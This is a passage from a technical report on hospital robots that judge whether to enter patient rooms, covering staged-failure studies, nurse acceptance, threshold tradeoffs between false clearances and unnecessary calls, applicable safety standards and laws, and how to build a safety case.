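Batra, Pioldi and colleagues (2026), in *RFM-HRI*, staged failures with a robotic crash cart, a trolley that holds emergency drugs and equipment. Twelve healthcare workers and 29 other people asked the cart for items, and it told them which drawer to open. An operator next to the cart, who appeared only to be supervising it, secretly controlled it and made it fail in four ways: it directed people to the wrong drawer, didn't name a drawer, waited three seconds before answering, or said it hadn't understood.

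The cart behaved like a robot that overstates its ability when it confidently pointed to the wrong drawer, and like one that understates it when it reported that it hadn't understood a perfectly clear request. People disliked both failures about equally. On scales from 1 to 5, the median ratings for each were 4 for unpleasantness and 2 for feeling in control, compared with 1 and 4 when the cart worked properly.

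The consequences could be very different in a real emergency, where the wrong drawer might contain the wrong drug. The number of complaints is therefore a poor guide to which error a hospital should reduce. A team that adjusted the robot's threshold until staff stopped complaining might cause it to attempt tasks it can't do safely.

Reactions also changed as failures accumulated. In the first trial, 45% of participants reported confusion as their main emotion. In later trials, confusion became less common and frustration more common, with frustration reaching 28% in the fourth. Because every session was short, the study can't show how people would feel after months of failures, but the Seattle nurses' experience suggests that frustration can last.

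After a failure, participants most often wanted the cart to ask a clarifying question, admit its mistake or name the right drawer. Speech made up 64% of the preferences they mentioned, although the paper is inconsistent about whether everyone could choose other options. The Spanish staff asked for an explanation after about 12% of the alarms for robot failures, which they had to fix, but after only 1% of the alarms about patients and doors. A good message from the wound-care robot might therefore be: "I can't reach the table because a tube is in the way. The kit is on my tray." The nurse would then know what to do before she reached the room.

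### What first impressions miss

Nurses can be enthusiastic about a robot before they have to depend on it. Friese, Klebbe and Heimann-Steinert (2026), in *Nurses’ Evaluation of a Service Robot for Inpatient Care*, had 30 people with nursing or care backgrounds try a service robot at the Charité hospital in Berlin. The robot is 175 cm tall, weighs 133 kg and moves at no more than 1.4 km/h. In a simulated ward, it passed on messages and delivered small items and drinks while participants took turns playing the nurse and the patient.

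Participants gave the robot a median score of 20 out of 21 for usability and 21 out of 28 for usefulness. Their intention to use it scored 224.5 out of 300 and correlated strongly with how useful they thought it was (0.74). Whether someone had used a robot before made no significant difference, though only nine people had.

These are good results for a prototype, and Friese and colleagues had involved nursing staff throughout its development. But each session lasted about 90 minutes and followed a script. The script included a misunderstood request, a refused drink and patients with a walker or wheelchair, but it didn't require the robot to get lost or call a nurse away from another patient. The scores therefore measure how nurses feel about a robot that mostly works. To predict whether nurses would still use it after six months, researchers would have to test it in sessions where it fails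 and calls for help at realistic rates.

### Is a cautious robot a safe one?

A robot can't directly injure a patient while it stays outside the room. This is the usual argument for caution, and it is a good reason to prefer an unnecessary call to a false clearance when the robot is unsure. But waiting outside is safe only if someone answers the call and the patient can wait.

In the invented trial, lowering the number of cleared jobs from 700 to 500 prevents five false clearances but raises the number of calls to nurses from 300 to 500. Suppose nurses overlook 1% of calls when there are 300, leaving three patients without a kit. If the extra calls make them overlook 3% of 500, 15 patients go without, 12 more than before. At 1.6%, the increase in missed calls would equal the five false clearances prevented. The stricter threshold could still be right, since a pulled line is much worse than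 a late dressing, but the hospital can't know this without counting unanswered calls as well as false clearances.

A stricter threshold also helps only in rooms that the robot recognises as difficult, so it won't keep the robot out if the camera misses a transparent tube. In the same trial, cutting the cleared jobs from 500 to 300 adds another 200 calls but prevents only one more failure. At that point, improving the camera or asking the nurse about tubes would help more than raising the threshold again.

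The Spanish robot's designers preferred false alarms to missed falls, but their caution didn't protect anyone because the robot was never in the room when a patient fell. Changing the alarm setting would have made no difference. Patients would have been safer if the robot had visited the highest-risk rooms more often, or if those rooms had had sensors that ran continuously.

The wound-care team should judge a threshold by what happens to the patient after the robot calls a nurse. It should record, for each call, how long the nurse takes to respond, what work the nurse had to interrupt, and when the kit reaches the bedside. If calls go unanswered at night, it may be safer to stop robot deliveries then, so that nurses know from the start that they have to bring the kit themselves.

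## Which standards and laws apply

A hospital can decide how many calls for help it will accept from a robot, but it has less freedom over injuries because product and workplace laws restrict what a maker may sell and how an employer may use it. Most of these laws set general duties and leave the technical detail to standards, which expert committees write and companies mostly follow voluntarily. Standards can still have legal effect, as in the European Union, where a maker can presume that its product meets a law's requirements if it follows a standard the European Commission has recognised for them. Which laws and standards apply to a hospital robot depends mainly on whether it is a medical device, a machine or both.

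### Medical device, machine or both

The legal definitions depend on what the maker intends the product to do, and much less on how dangerous it is:

- **European Union:** The Medical Device Regulation (2017/745) covers any apparatus or software that its maker intends for a medical purpose in people. These purposes include diagnosing, preventing, monitoring, predicting and treating disease, and compensating for an injury or disability.
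- **United States:** Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a device can be a machine that its maker intends for diagnosing, curing, treating or preventing disease, or for affecting the structure or function of the body.
- **Great Britain:** The Medical Devices Regulations 2002 follow an older EU definition, which is much the same but doesn't mention prediction.

In EU law, a machine is roughly a set of linked parts, at least one of which moves, with a drive system that doesn't rely on human or animal effort. Every robot with wheels or an arm fits this description. If a robot is also a medical device, it has to meet the machinery requirements wherever they are more specific than those in device law. For three common jobs, the likely result is:

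| Job | European Union | United States | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bringing supplies | Machine | Not a device; no federal approval before sale | Machine |
| Taking vital signs | Device (probably class IIa) and machine | Device (class II for blood pressure), cleared by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Device (probably class IIa) |
| Helping a patient move | Usually a device (class I if it counts as a hoist) and machine | Usually a device; ordinary patient lifts need no FDA clearance | Usually a device (class I if it counts as a hoist) |

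Some robots do more than one of these jobs. In its guidance on robot safety, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2019) gives the example of a robot that serves food and also dispenses medication to a patient. Its maker should consider both the machinery and the medical standards. Similar machines can also fall into different categories because they have different purposes. ISO lists a robot that transfers a patient between bed and wheelchair as medical, but not an exoskeleton that helps a healthcare worker lift a patient.

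A medical device's class doesn't closely match the physical harm it can do. In the EU, a class IIa blood-pressure monitor needs a certificate from an independent assessor, known as a *notified body*, while the maker of an ordinary class I hoist can declare its own compliance, even though a robot that drops a patient can do more damage than one that inflates a cuff. The US rules may avoid this problem, because their exemption for patient lifts doesn't cover devices that use a fundamentally different technology, and a robot that decides by itself when to lift someone might well count as one.

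The wound-care robot counts as a machine rather than a medical device, because it carries dressings to a table and doesn't treat anyone. In its self-assessment before entering, it checks whether the patient is awake and in bed, and it tells the nurse if the patient doesn't respond. These checks are probably still part of making a delivery. But if the maker advertises the robot as a way to spot patients who have lost consciousness, that gives it a monitoring purpose, and the same camera and software could become a medical device. The team should therefore check the sales brochure as well as the design.

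### Safety standards for service robots

The best-known robot safety standard doesn't cover hospital robots. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025), or ISO 10218-1, applies to industrial robots and explicitly excludes medical robots, healthcare robots and service robots in places open to the public. It also excludes uses with hygiene requirements and the hazards of mounting an arm on a mobile base. If the wound-care robot's maker buys an arm certified to this standard, the certificate is useful evidence of the arm's safety in a factory, but not on a mobile base beside a patient's bed.

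The closest match is ISO 13482. The current edition, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), covers robots that fetch things, support people's movements or carry people. It doesn't fit a hospital ward well because, according to ISO's guidance, the typical user of a personal care robot is a lay person who isn't a patient. Nurses use the wound-care robot, and the person closest to its arm is a patient.

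A new edition of ISO 13482 should fit better. The draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), extends the standard to professional services but excludes robots that are medical devices. Its clauses on using lifts, cybersecurity, mental stress and moving a robot in an emergency all matter in a hospital. ISO registered the final draft for formal approval in July 2025, and its web page for *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* lists the draft as in the approval phase. *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, a webinar by the testing company Intertek, refers to an "updated EN ISO 13482:2026 standard". This suggests that the new edition is out or close to it, but it isn't confirmation from ISO, so the team should check ISO's catalogue before choosing an edition.

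Both editions address robots' decisions. BSI's *Robots at your service*, a consumer guide from Britain's national standards body, explains that the 2014 edition includes requirements to make wrong decisions less likely and to limit the harm they cause. For example, a robot that carries people should check that its passenger is seated before moving. The guide adds that the standard is voluntary but that a court could use it as a benchmark after an accident.

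ISO's guidance assumes that robots make only simple decisions and that the maker bears full responsibility for them. If the hospital uses the robot as intended, it isn't responsible for harm from the robot's own decisions. This changes if someone alters the software beyond the maker's specified limits, because that person must then do a new risk assessment. A ward manager who lowers the entry threshold on a busy night might exceed those limits. The maker should therefore either lock the threshold or state the range within which the hospital may change it.

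The guidance includes a worked example that closely resembles the wound-care robot: a 150 kg machine with wheels, one arm and a tray that fetches objects almost entirely by itself. ISO puts it in the high-risk group because it has an arm and is neither small nor light. But the example robot works in the homes of elderly people, and ISO warns that even identical robots pose different risks in different surroundings or with different users. The risk partly depends on whether a person can notice the danger and has time to get out of the way. A patient attached to an infusion pump usually can't avoid a danger that someone in a kitchen often could.

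UL 3300, a North American safety standard for service and other robots, covers hazards such as fire, electric shock and unsafe movement. ISO 31101 sets out how organisations that provide services with robots should manage safety. It is more useful for the entry decision, because someone at the hospital has to keep the operating conditions up to date, train staff and investigate false clearances. Neither standard sets a success rate for a robot's estimate of its own ability. ISO is also drafting *Robotics — Safety requirements*, a standard for requirements common to service and industrial robots, which was still a working draft in April 2026.

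### Is the self-assessment a safety function?

Engineers have to build a robot's *safety functions* to a much stricter standard than most of its software, which only has to work well enough. A safety function reduces a risk, and that risk could rise if the function fails. The protective stop is clearly a safety function, but the self-assessment may or may not be one, depending on how the team uses it.

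The self-assessment is not a safety function if the team shows that the robot would be safe enough even if it entered every room that meets its operating conditions. In that case, the fixed rules, the nurse's check for tubes and the protective stop provide the protection, and the self-assessment only avoids wasted trips. But in the invented trial, the robot would have failed at 9.7% of jobs without self-assessment, compared with 1.0% of the jobs it cleared. If the team uses the 1.0% to argue that the robot will rarely hurt anyone, it is relying on the self-assessment for safety, even if the manual doesn't call it a safety function.

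ISO 13849-1, which ISO 13482 uses, grades safety functions by *performance level*:

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours |
|---|---|
| a | 10 to 100 |
| b | 3 to 10 |
| c | 1 to 3 |
| d | 0.1 to 1 |
| e | 0.01 to 0.1 |

Engineers determine the level a function needs from how serious the injury could be, how often or how long people are exposed, and whether they can avoid the harm. A pulled infusion line can injure a patient seriously, and the patient can't move out of the way. The function therefore needs level d if exposure is rare and short, and level e if it is frequent or long. ISO 13482 recommends levels for typical robots, but a maker has to determine the levels for its own robot and document its reasons if it chooses a lower one.

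A self-assessment that learns from data falls far short of these levels. If each cleared delivery in the invented trial took three minutes in the room, the robot spent 35 hours in rooms and failed seven times, or once every five hours. If one failure in ten could injure someone, the robot would fail dangerously once every 50 hours. Level d allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours, a rate 20,000 times lower.

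The comparison is rough because the failure rates in ISO 13849-1 mainly describe hardware faults. The standard addresses software mistakes through rules for designing and checking software. A camera that works as designed but misses a transparent tube doesn't fit easily into either category. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have published a technical report on using AI in safety functions, ISO/IEC TR 5469, but it offers guidance rather than requirements that a maker can certify against.

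The most practical solution is to keep the self-assessment out of the safety argument and rely on parts that engineers can test to level d. This works for collisions, which the protective stop can prevent, but not for thin tubes, which the stop may miss. For that hazard, the team needs the nurse's check, a more sensitive arm or a rule that keeps the robot out of rooms with infusion lines. Without any of these, the self-assessment is the patient's only protection, and nobody can show that it is reliable enough.

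### European rules for machines that use AI

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces an older directive. It applies from 20 January 2027, after a correction moved the date back by six days, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions. Several of its requirements bear directly on a robot that decides whether to enter a room:

- If machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function, an independent body has to assess that part of the machine. The maker can't do it alone.
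- Control systems with self-evolving behaviour must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. They must also allow people to correct it at any time.
- The machine must be able to record data about the safety-related decisions its software makes, and the data must be kept for a year.
- Autonomous mobile machines must, where relevant, have a supervisory function that lets a person receive information and stop the machine remotely. If this function isn't active, the machine must not be able to operate.

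The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". A network that keeps learning on the ward clearly qualifies, but one that the maker trained and then froze might not. The wound-care team would be wise to assume it does, since an independent assessment is easier to arrange before the robot goes on sale than after an accident.

The requirement for supervision could also rule out some designs, such as a robot that continues a delivery after its supervisor's connection has failed. However, the rule requires a working supervisory function, not necessarily a person watching every delivery.

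The EU's AI Act originally added further duties for "high-risk" AI in machines. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this when it came into force on 27 July 2026. The law firm Cooley explains that most of the AI Act's high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, an annotated copy of the text, shows that these requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. According to EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, manufacturers should in principle no longer need separate assessments for the AI component and the complete machine.

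The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy, and its duties to monitor products after sale and report serious incidents. The list of articles to carry over omits Article 26, which sets duties for organisations that use high-risk AI, such as assigning competent people to oversee it. A hospital with a delivery robot may therefore have fewer duties under EU AI law than one with a robot that takes blood pressure, although workplace safety law applies to both.

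Whether a self-assessment is high-risk AI depends partly on how the maker describes it. Under the introduction to the European Union's amendment, AI performs a safety function if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI intended solely for automation, convenience or "service efficiency" doesn't count. A maker could therefore escape the stricter rules by presenting the self-assessment as a way to avoid wasted trips.

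The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a narrower exemption for functions that only assist users or optimise performance, provided their failure poses no risk to health or safety. A robot that wrongly enters a room can hurt someone, so on this reading, calling its self-assessment an efficiency feature shouldn't be enough to qualify. The maker also can't tell a regulator that the self-assessment is there for efficiency and then tell a hospital that it keeps patients safe.

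### If the robot is a medical device

If a blood-pressure cuff is added to the wound-care robot, the maker then has to manage risk according to device law, usually by following ISO 14971. This standard defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it is. The maker lists the hazards, estimates the risks, reduces them and checks that each measure works. The maker also decides which risks are acceptable, because the standard sets no limits.

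If an infusion line hangs across the robot's path in 2% of rooms and the camera misses one in ten of these lines, the robot drives towards an unseen line on 0.2% of its visits. If a quarter of those visits injure the patient, the risk is one injury in 2,000 visits, which is 50 times the limit of one in 100,000 that the team considered earlier. If a nurse also checks for lines and overlooks only one in 50, the risk falls to one in 100,000, provided her mistakes are unrelated to the camera's. If both tend to miss lines in dim rooms, the risk will be higher.

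Several IEC standards add detail:

- **IEC 60601-1** covers the safety of medical electrical equipment. A central idea is *essential performance*, which is clinical performance that would create an unacceptable risk if it were lost or fell below the maker's limits. For this robot, it might include accurate blood-pressure readings and releasing the cuff. Entering the room isn't a clinical function, so the maker would normally treat a wrong entry as a safety problem under its risk management.
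- **IEC TR 60601-4-1** gives guidance on equipment with a degree of autonomy. It describes autonomy in terms of who monitors the situation, generates the options, selects one and carries it out. The wound-care robot does all four at the door, but if a nurse has to approve each entry, she makes the selection.
- **IEC 62304** covers software development. When makers classify software by the harm it could cause, they have to assume that it will fail. A well-calibrated self-assessment therefore doesn't earn a lower class. A separate safeguard outside the software might.
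- **IEC 62366-1** covers use errors, where someone's action or failure to act has a result that neither the maker intended nor the user expected. Examples are a nurse who confirms that the lines are clear without looking, or who reads "97% confident" as "safe".

Makers normally test for use errors by watching people use the finished product. The FDA's guidance suggests at least 15 participants from each group of users. This is enough to find common misunderstandings, but not rare ones. If 15 nurses all read the robot's message correctly, the true error rate could still be as high as 18%. The team should run the test during a realistic shift, because a nurse who reads every message carefully in a quiet room may not when four other patients are waiting.

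In the EU, this version of the robot would probably need a notified body's certificate. That matters under the AI Act, whose main high-risk regime still covers medical devices, although the Omnibus moved machinery out of it. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the device needs an independent assessment. From 2 August 2028, when the high-risk duties apply, the maker will have to give the system an "appropriate" level of accuracy and declare it in the instructions. For the self-assessment, a useful declaration would be a false clearance rate of 1.0% with an upper bound of 1.9%, along with the types of room in the trial. Readers could not tell from a figure such as "99% accurate" which errors the robot makes.

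A blood-pressure robot in class IIa can fall under the AI Act's high-risk rules. Device law doesn't bring a patient-moving robot in class I under those rules, because no notified body has to assess it, though the machinery rules may still require an independent assessment of its learned safety functions. Cooley also notes that makers can keep selling a product type that was lawfully on the market before the deadline, unless they significantly change its design. Some robots may therefore stay outside the new rules for years.

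### Approving software changes in advance

Medical-device makers in the United States usually have to submit a new application to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is a problem for machine-learning software, which makers may want to update every few weeks. The FDA lets them include a *predetermined change control plan* in the original application. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make the changes it describes without a new application.

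A plan has three parts. For the robot with the blood-pressure cuff, they might be:

1. **The changes:** The maker will retrain the camera software to recognise more types of tube.
2. **The method for testing them:** Each new version must repeat the staged tests with dummy lines and clear at least 700 test jobs. The maker will release it only if the upper bound on false clearances is below 2%.
3. **Their likely effects:** The new version may miss fewer tubes but refuse more rooms with drip stands, so the maker will check whether the sickest patients get fewer visits.

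A plan can't cover changes that would make the robot a different product, so teaching it to lift patients would need a new application. The maker should also be careful about changes that only seem small. In the invented trial, lowering the threshold from 99% to 97% cleared 850 jobs instead of 700, but produced more than four times as many false clearances.

Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, changes that the maker planned and documented at the original assessment don't count as substantial modifications. A delivery robot in the United States needs no FDA plan because it isn't a medical device, so its maker could change the entry software overnight. The hospital would have to require notice and testing in its contract.

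### Clinical safety in the NHS

England has two standards that could cover the robot even if it isn't a medical device. DCB0129 applies to the makers of health IT systems, and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy them. Both define a health IT system broadly, as a product that provides electronic information for health or social care. A cart that follows a fixed route probably doesn't qualify. The wound-care robot reads fall risk and isolation status from the patient record and sends nurses messages about patients, so it is much more likely to qualify.

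Each organisation must keep a hazard log, produce a clinical safety report and appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with suitable training. Most usefully, under the two standards the hospital can't simply accept the maker's analysis. A maker might assume that nurses answer calls within two minutes, and only the hospital can find out that they take 20 minutes at night. The officers have to judge whether the remaining risks are acceptable, but neither standard specifies how accurate a robot's self-assessment should be.

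### Who checks, and against what

| Law or standard | Reliability it sets | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482 | A performance level for each safety function, from the maker's risk assessment | The maker, which may hire a test laboratory |
| ISO 31101 | None for the robot's estimates | The organisation running the service, and an auditor if it wants a certificate |
| EU Machinery Regulation | No number | The maker, or an independent body for learned safety functions |
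| EU Medical Device Regulation | Acceptable risk in relation to the benefit | A notified body for class IIa and above |
| EU AI Act, for devices | An "appropriate" accuracy, which the maker declares | The notified body, with the device assessment |
| US device law | For most class II devices, as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale | The FDA, unless the device is exempt |
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Clinical risk that the organisation can justify | Clinical safety officers at the maker and the hospital |

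The same delivery robot could therefore go on sale after an independent assessment in one country and with no outside check in another. Even an independent assessor reviews the maker's evidence and doesn't normally run 1,000 test deliveries on the hospital's own ward.

### Reporting injuries and near misses

The duty to report an accident also depends on whether the robot is a device. If the robot with the cuff hurts a patient in the EU, its maker must report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days. The limit is 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in health, and 2 days for a serious threat to public health. Great Britain has had the same time limits since June 2025. Serious incidents include events that might have led to death or serious harm, so a false clearance in which the arm tugs an infusion line without pulling it out could count.

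In the United States, a device's maker has 30 days to report a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. The deadline is five working days if urgent action is needed to protect the public. Hospitals have ten working days to report a death to the FDA and the maker, and a serious injury to the maker.

The reporting rules for a delivery robot are much weaker. In the EU, the maker must inform the authorities immediately if it has reason to believe that its machine presents a risk, but there is no fixed deadline for reporting individual accidents. The requirements due by August 2028 should add incident reporting for high-risk AI in machinery. In the United States, the FDA's reporting rules don't apply. Employers must report a worker's death to the safety regulator within eight hours and a worker's admission to hospital within 24, but this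 rule doesn't cover patients. British workplace law also covers certain serious injuries to people who aren't at work, if the accident happens in a hospital.

If a robot's arm catches a tube, whether a regulator hears about it could therefore depend on whether the robot was carrying a blood-pressure cuff or a dressing. The wound-care hospital should voluntarily apply the device rules to its delivery robot. It should also send the maker every false clearance and the estimate that preceded it, even when nobody was harmed. No reporting law covers unnecessary calls, so the maker will learn about them only if the hospital agrees to share its records.

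### What the standards leave open

None of these standards or laws sets a maximum rate of false clearances or specifies how closely a robot's estimates should match its results. They also don't specify how many rooms a test should include, how to count failures that a nurse prevents, or how many unnecessary calls make a robot unsafe. The test methods for ISO 13482 (ISO, 2020) include detailed tests for noise, surface temperature, collisions, slopes and steps, but their chapter on the reliability of autonomous decisions contains only one specific test, for identifying objects. A robot could pass that test by telling a cup from a vase and still badly misjudge its chances of reaching a table.

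*Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) also found few if any applicable standards for robots in public spaces. For a robot in a public library, the researchers chose ISO 13482 and a specification for industrial robots that work alongside people. They covered nearly all their test obstacles in dull cloth or denim, which makes sense for testing whether a robot detects people's legs. A hospital would have to add its own test pieces, starting with a transparent tube.

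Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, argue that ISO's robot standards cover physical safety but not whether a robot can recognise the limits of its authority or when to decline. This slightly overstates the gap, since ISO 13482 has a clause on autonomous decisions, but they are right that it provides no measure of a robot's judgement. Their company, Wybe Labs, proposes its own certification scheme to fill the gap. Under the scheme, physical assistance to patients would always need live supervision. For a robot that works near people in an institution, an illustrative threshold is at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours.

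That threshold allows one intervention in 400 hours. But a robot that meets it exactly over 400 hours could have a true rate of up to about 1.2 interventions per 100 hours, nearly five times the limit. To be 95% confident of meeting the limit, it would need about 1,200 hours without an intervention. Eide and Holt call their figures proposals that nobody has yet validated, and a hospital should treat them as such.

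Until a standard provides numbers, the hospital can write its own requirements into the purchase contract. For the wound-care robot, the contract might require an upper bound of 2% on false clearances in at least 100 of the hospital's own rooms, no contact with a dummy line in the staged tests, and a new trial after any update that changes entry decisions. No law requires these terms, and the maker may object for that reason, but it is asking the hospital to trust an estimate that no regulator has set a standard for.

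## Building the safety case and widening permission in stages

Since no law or standard sets a pass mark for the robot's self-assessment, the hospital has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. By now the wound-care team has operating conditions, a hazard table and the results of 1,000 test deliveries. To explain how these support letting the robot enter a patient room alone, the team writes a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place.

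### Claims, evidence and objections

A safety case begins with a claim that somebody could dispute, such as "the robot stays out of isolation rooms". The team splits the claim into smaller ones until it can support each one directly, for example with a test result. It also records its assumptions and the conditions in which the claim holds. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) presents such arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols in which lines connect each claim to the evidence below it.

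The safety case should also explain, next to each test result, why the result can be trusted. For example, two failures in 500 cleared deliveries is a good result only if the person scoring the videos didn't know what the robot had predicted and the rooms were typical of the ward.

The FDA already asks makers of infusion pumps for safety cases, according to *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018). The paper also lists several criticisms: people who write safety cases get little guidance on how to argue well, they are prone to confirmation bias, and a safety case doesn't capture how confident they are.

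Confirmation bias is a particular danger because the people who write the safety case usually want the hospital to approve the robot. Somebody outside the project should write the strongest objection to each claim, and the claim should stay open until there is evidence to resolve the objection. Confidence in the whole case also falls as it depends on more claims. If the hospital is 95% sure of each of four claims and needs all of them to be true, it can be only about 81% sure of the whole case, assuming its doubts are unrelated.

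The hospital can accept the case as written, reject it, or accept a narrower claim, such as one that excludes patients with infusion lines.

### AMLAS for the parts that learn

The University of York has published two guides that help teams build these arguments. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, deal with components that learn from data. Suppose that the wound-care robot's maker trains camera software to spot infusion lines. The six stages of AMLAS might go like this:

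1. **Scope.** The team works out how a missed line could hurt a patient and what else would prevent the injury. If a nurse also checks for lines, the software carries less of the burden.
2. **Requirements.** "Don't snag a line" becomes something testers can measure, such as detecting 98% of lines at least 3 mm thick from two metres away.
3. **Data.** The developers collect images of lines in bright and dim rooms, against different bedding and on different stands.
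4. **Training.** They choose between candidate models by weighing missed lines against false alarms, and record their reasons.
5. **Verification.** The team tests the chosen model on images that played no part in its development, with more than the usual share of hard cases.
6. **Deployment.** The team tests the software on the robot itself, because a version small enough for the robot's computer may be less accurate. It repeats this stage for every update.

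Paterson and colleagues give the example of verifying software that detects road signs. They describe adding artificial fog to the images until the software no longer meets its requirement, and comparing that amount of fog with what a car would normally encounter. The wound-care team could dim its images in the same way to find how dark a room can be before the software starts to miss lines.

AMLAS focuses on software that developers train on labelled examples and then freeze. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) extends it to software that learns by trial and error. Paterson and colleagues say they are mainly concerned with traditional networks, such as image classifiers, rather than generative models, which leaves a gap for robots whose arms run on vision-language-action models. Several groups have applied AMLAS, including to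 a wildfire alert system and automatic emergency braking, so it is usable, but Paterson and colleagues don't report whether it prevents accidents.

### SACE for the whole robot

Even excellent line-detecting software doesn't make the robot safe if nurses ignore its calls. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts with the whole system. Its top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. It divides this into two claims, one about safety inside the operating conditions and one about safety outside them.

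To assess operation inside the conditions, the analysts list each decision the robot makes and, for every option, compare what is in the room with what the robot has detected. If a line hangs across the route and the robot hasn't detected it, entering is hazardous. But refusing to enter can be hazardous too. In one of SACE's examples, a self-driving car stops at a roundabout for a cyclist who isn't there, and another driver could hit it from behind. The wound-care team's hazard table already includes unnecessary calls for a similar reason.

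The conditions also need enough detail to reflect what the robot's sensors can't detect. SACE describes an office robot whose laser scanner can't detect translucent doors, so the team needs to specify what the doors are made of. For the same reason, the wound-care robot's conditions should distinguish clear tubes from coloured ones.

When the robot is outside its permitted conditions, it has to recognise this, hand over control safely and follow a low-risk plan in the meantime. Sensors are imperfect, so the robot should work to tighter limits than the written ones. In SACE, a drone that can fly safely in winds of up to 15 km/h treats 12 km/h as its limit. If the wound-care robot needs a metre of free space beside the bed, it could insist on 1.1 metres. It also shouldn't stop and restart each time its visitor count changes between one and two. It could treat the room as outside its conditions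 for a minimum time after the first count of two.

SACE can be applied only after somebody has defined "sufficiently safe", and it doesn't cover safety management after the system enters service. Hawkins and colleagues warn that the people who judge whether a risk is acceptable are often not the people exposed to it. Patients would bear most of the risk from the wound-care robot, so the group that accepts or rejects its safety case should include patient representatives as well as managers and engineers.

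### What clinical examples add

Intravenous medication is the closest clinical precedent. The SAM project at Royal Derby Hospital examined autonomous systems for it, and SACE uses an autonomous insulin pump in intensive care as an example. The pump can raise, lower, maintain or stop the infusion. Accurate sensing alone doesn't make it safe, because it could correctly detect that a patient's blood sugar has risen and still harm the patient by leaving the rate unchanged.

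Two of SACE's suggestions for the pump also suit the wound-care robot. One is a safety requirement that the pump's alarms must not unnecessarily distract nurses from other work. The other is to restrict what the pump can do if it loses its connection to the patient records, so that it might be unable to change the infusion rate until the connection returns or a healthcare professional acts. Similarly, a delivery robot that loses the connection should not enter any room, because it can no longer check the patient's isolation status.

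Paterson and colleagues report on two real clinical systems. Festor and colleagues applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. Defining the scope and safety requirements was difficult because sepsis and its treatment are so uncertain. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work out together which treatments would be unsafe.

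The other system helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. After deployment, users found that the software could correctly classify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the affected tissue. The designers had not identified this hazard, so the team re-evaluated its hazard analysis. The wound-care robot could have a similar problem if its written standard counts a delivery as successful even when the robot has put the kit on top of the patient's call button.

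### A short safety case for the wound-care robot

The team first has to choose a threshold for entry. In the trial, nurses lost the least time when the robot cleared 500 of the 1,000 jobs, so the safety case uses that threshold. The top claim is:

*Between 08:00 and 20:00, in rooms 1 to 20 of the surgical ward, the robot can take a sealed wound-care kit to the bedside table with no member of staff beside it, at a level of risk that the hospital has agreed to accept.*

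The hospital might accept at most 2% failures among cleared deliveries, harm of any kind in fewer than one in 1,000 entries, and serious injury in fewer than one in 100,000. Four claims support the top one:

| Claim | Evidence so far | Strongest objection | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-assessment:** no more than 2% of cleared deliveries fail | Two failures in 500 | The team chose the threshold after seeing these results, and some patients had many deliveries | A new trial with the threshold fixed and few deliveries to each patient |
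| **Prohibitions:** the robot never enters a prohibited room | Software tests of each rule | The patient record may be out of date | An audit of how long staff take to record isolation and fall risk, plus tests with wrong or missing entries |
| **Independent stop:** the robot stops before contact causes serious injury | Engineers' tests of the bumper, scanner and arm | A thin tube may come out before the arm detects any resistance | Pull tests with dummy lines of every type on the ward |
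| **Staff response:** someone answers urgent calls in time | Timed calls during the trial | Nurses may stop responding after months of unnecessary calls | Response times over several months, including surprise drills |

The first objection is fairly easy to answer because the top claim covers only the 20 listed rooms. The team doesn't have to show that the results apply to other rooms, and repeat visits to a room matter less, though repeat visits to a patient still matter. If the new trial includes 500 cleared deliveries, with at most five to any patient and the same correlation of 0.05, it provides as much information as about 420 independent deliveries. With three failures or fewer, the upper bound would be at most about 1.7%, which is within the limit.

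The objection about tubes could invalidate the claim. If a dummy line comes out before the arm stops, the team would have to fit a more sensitive arm or exclude patients with lines.

The objection about staff is the hardest to settle quickly. The robot calls staff about ten times a day at this threshold, and about eight of those calls are unnecessary. Menon explains in *Considering human/machine interactions* that people who lose patience with a home-care robot may ignore its prompts or switch it off. In a study she cites, drivers wanted to be able to turn off an irritating speed warning even though they agreed it was useful. She suggests that a robot delay or drop less important messages when people start to disengage. The wound-care robot could send routine refusals silently to the nurse's phone and save its alarm for emergencies. But the nurse still has to acknowledge each refusal, or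 a patient could go without a kit.

The claims can also fail together. If the Wi-Fi goes down, the robot can't check the patient record or call a nurse, which undermines both the prohibitions and the staff response. The team should disconnect the network during testing and confirm that the robot stays out of rooms, or leaves the one it is in.

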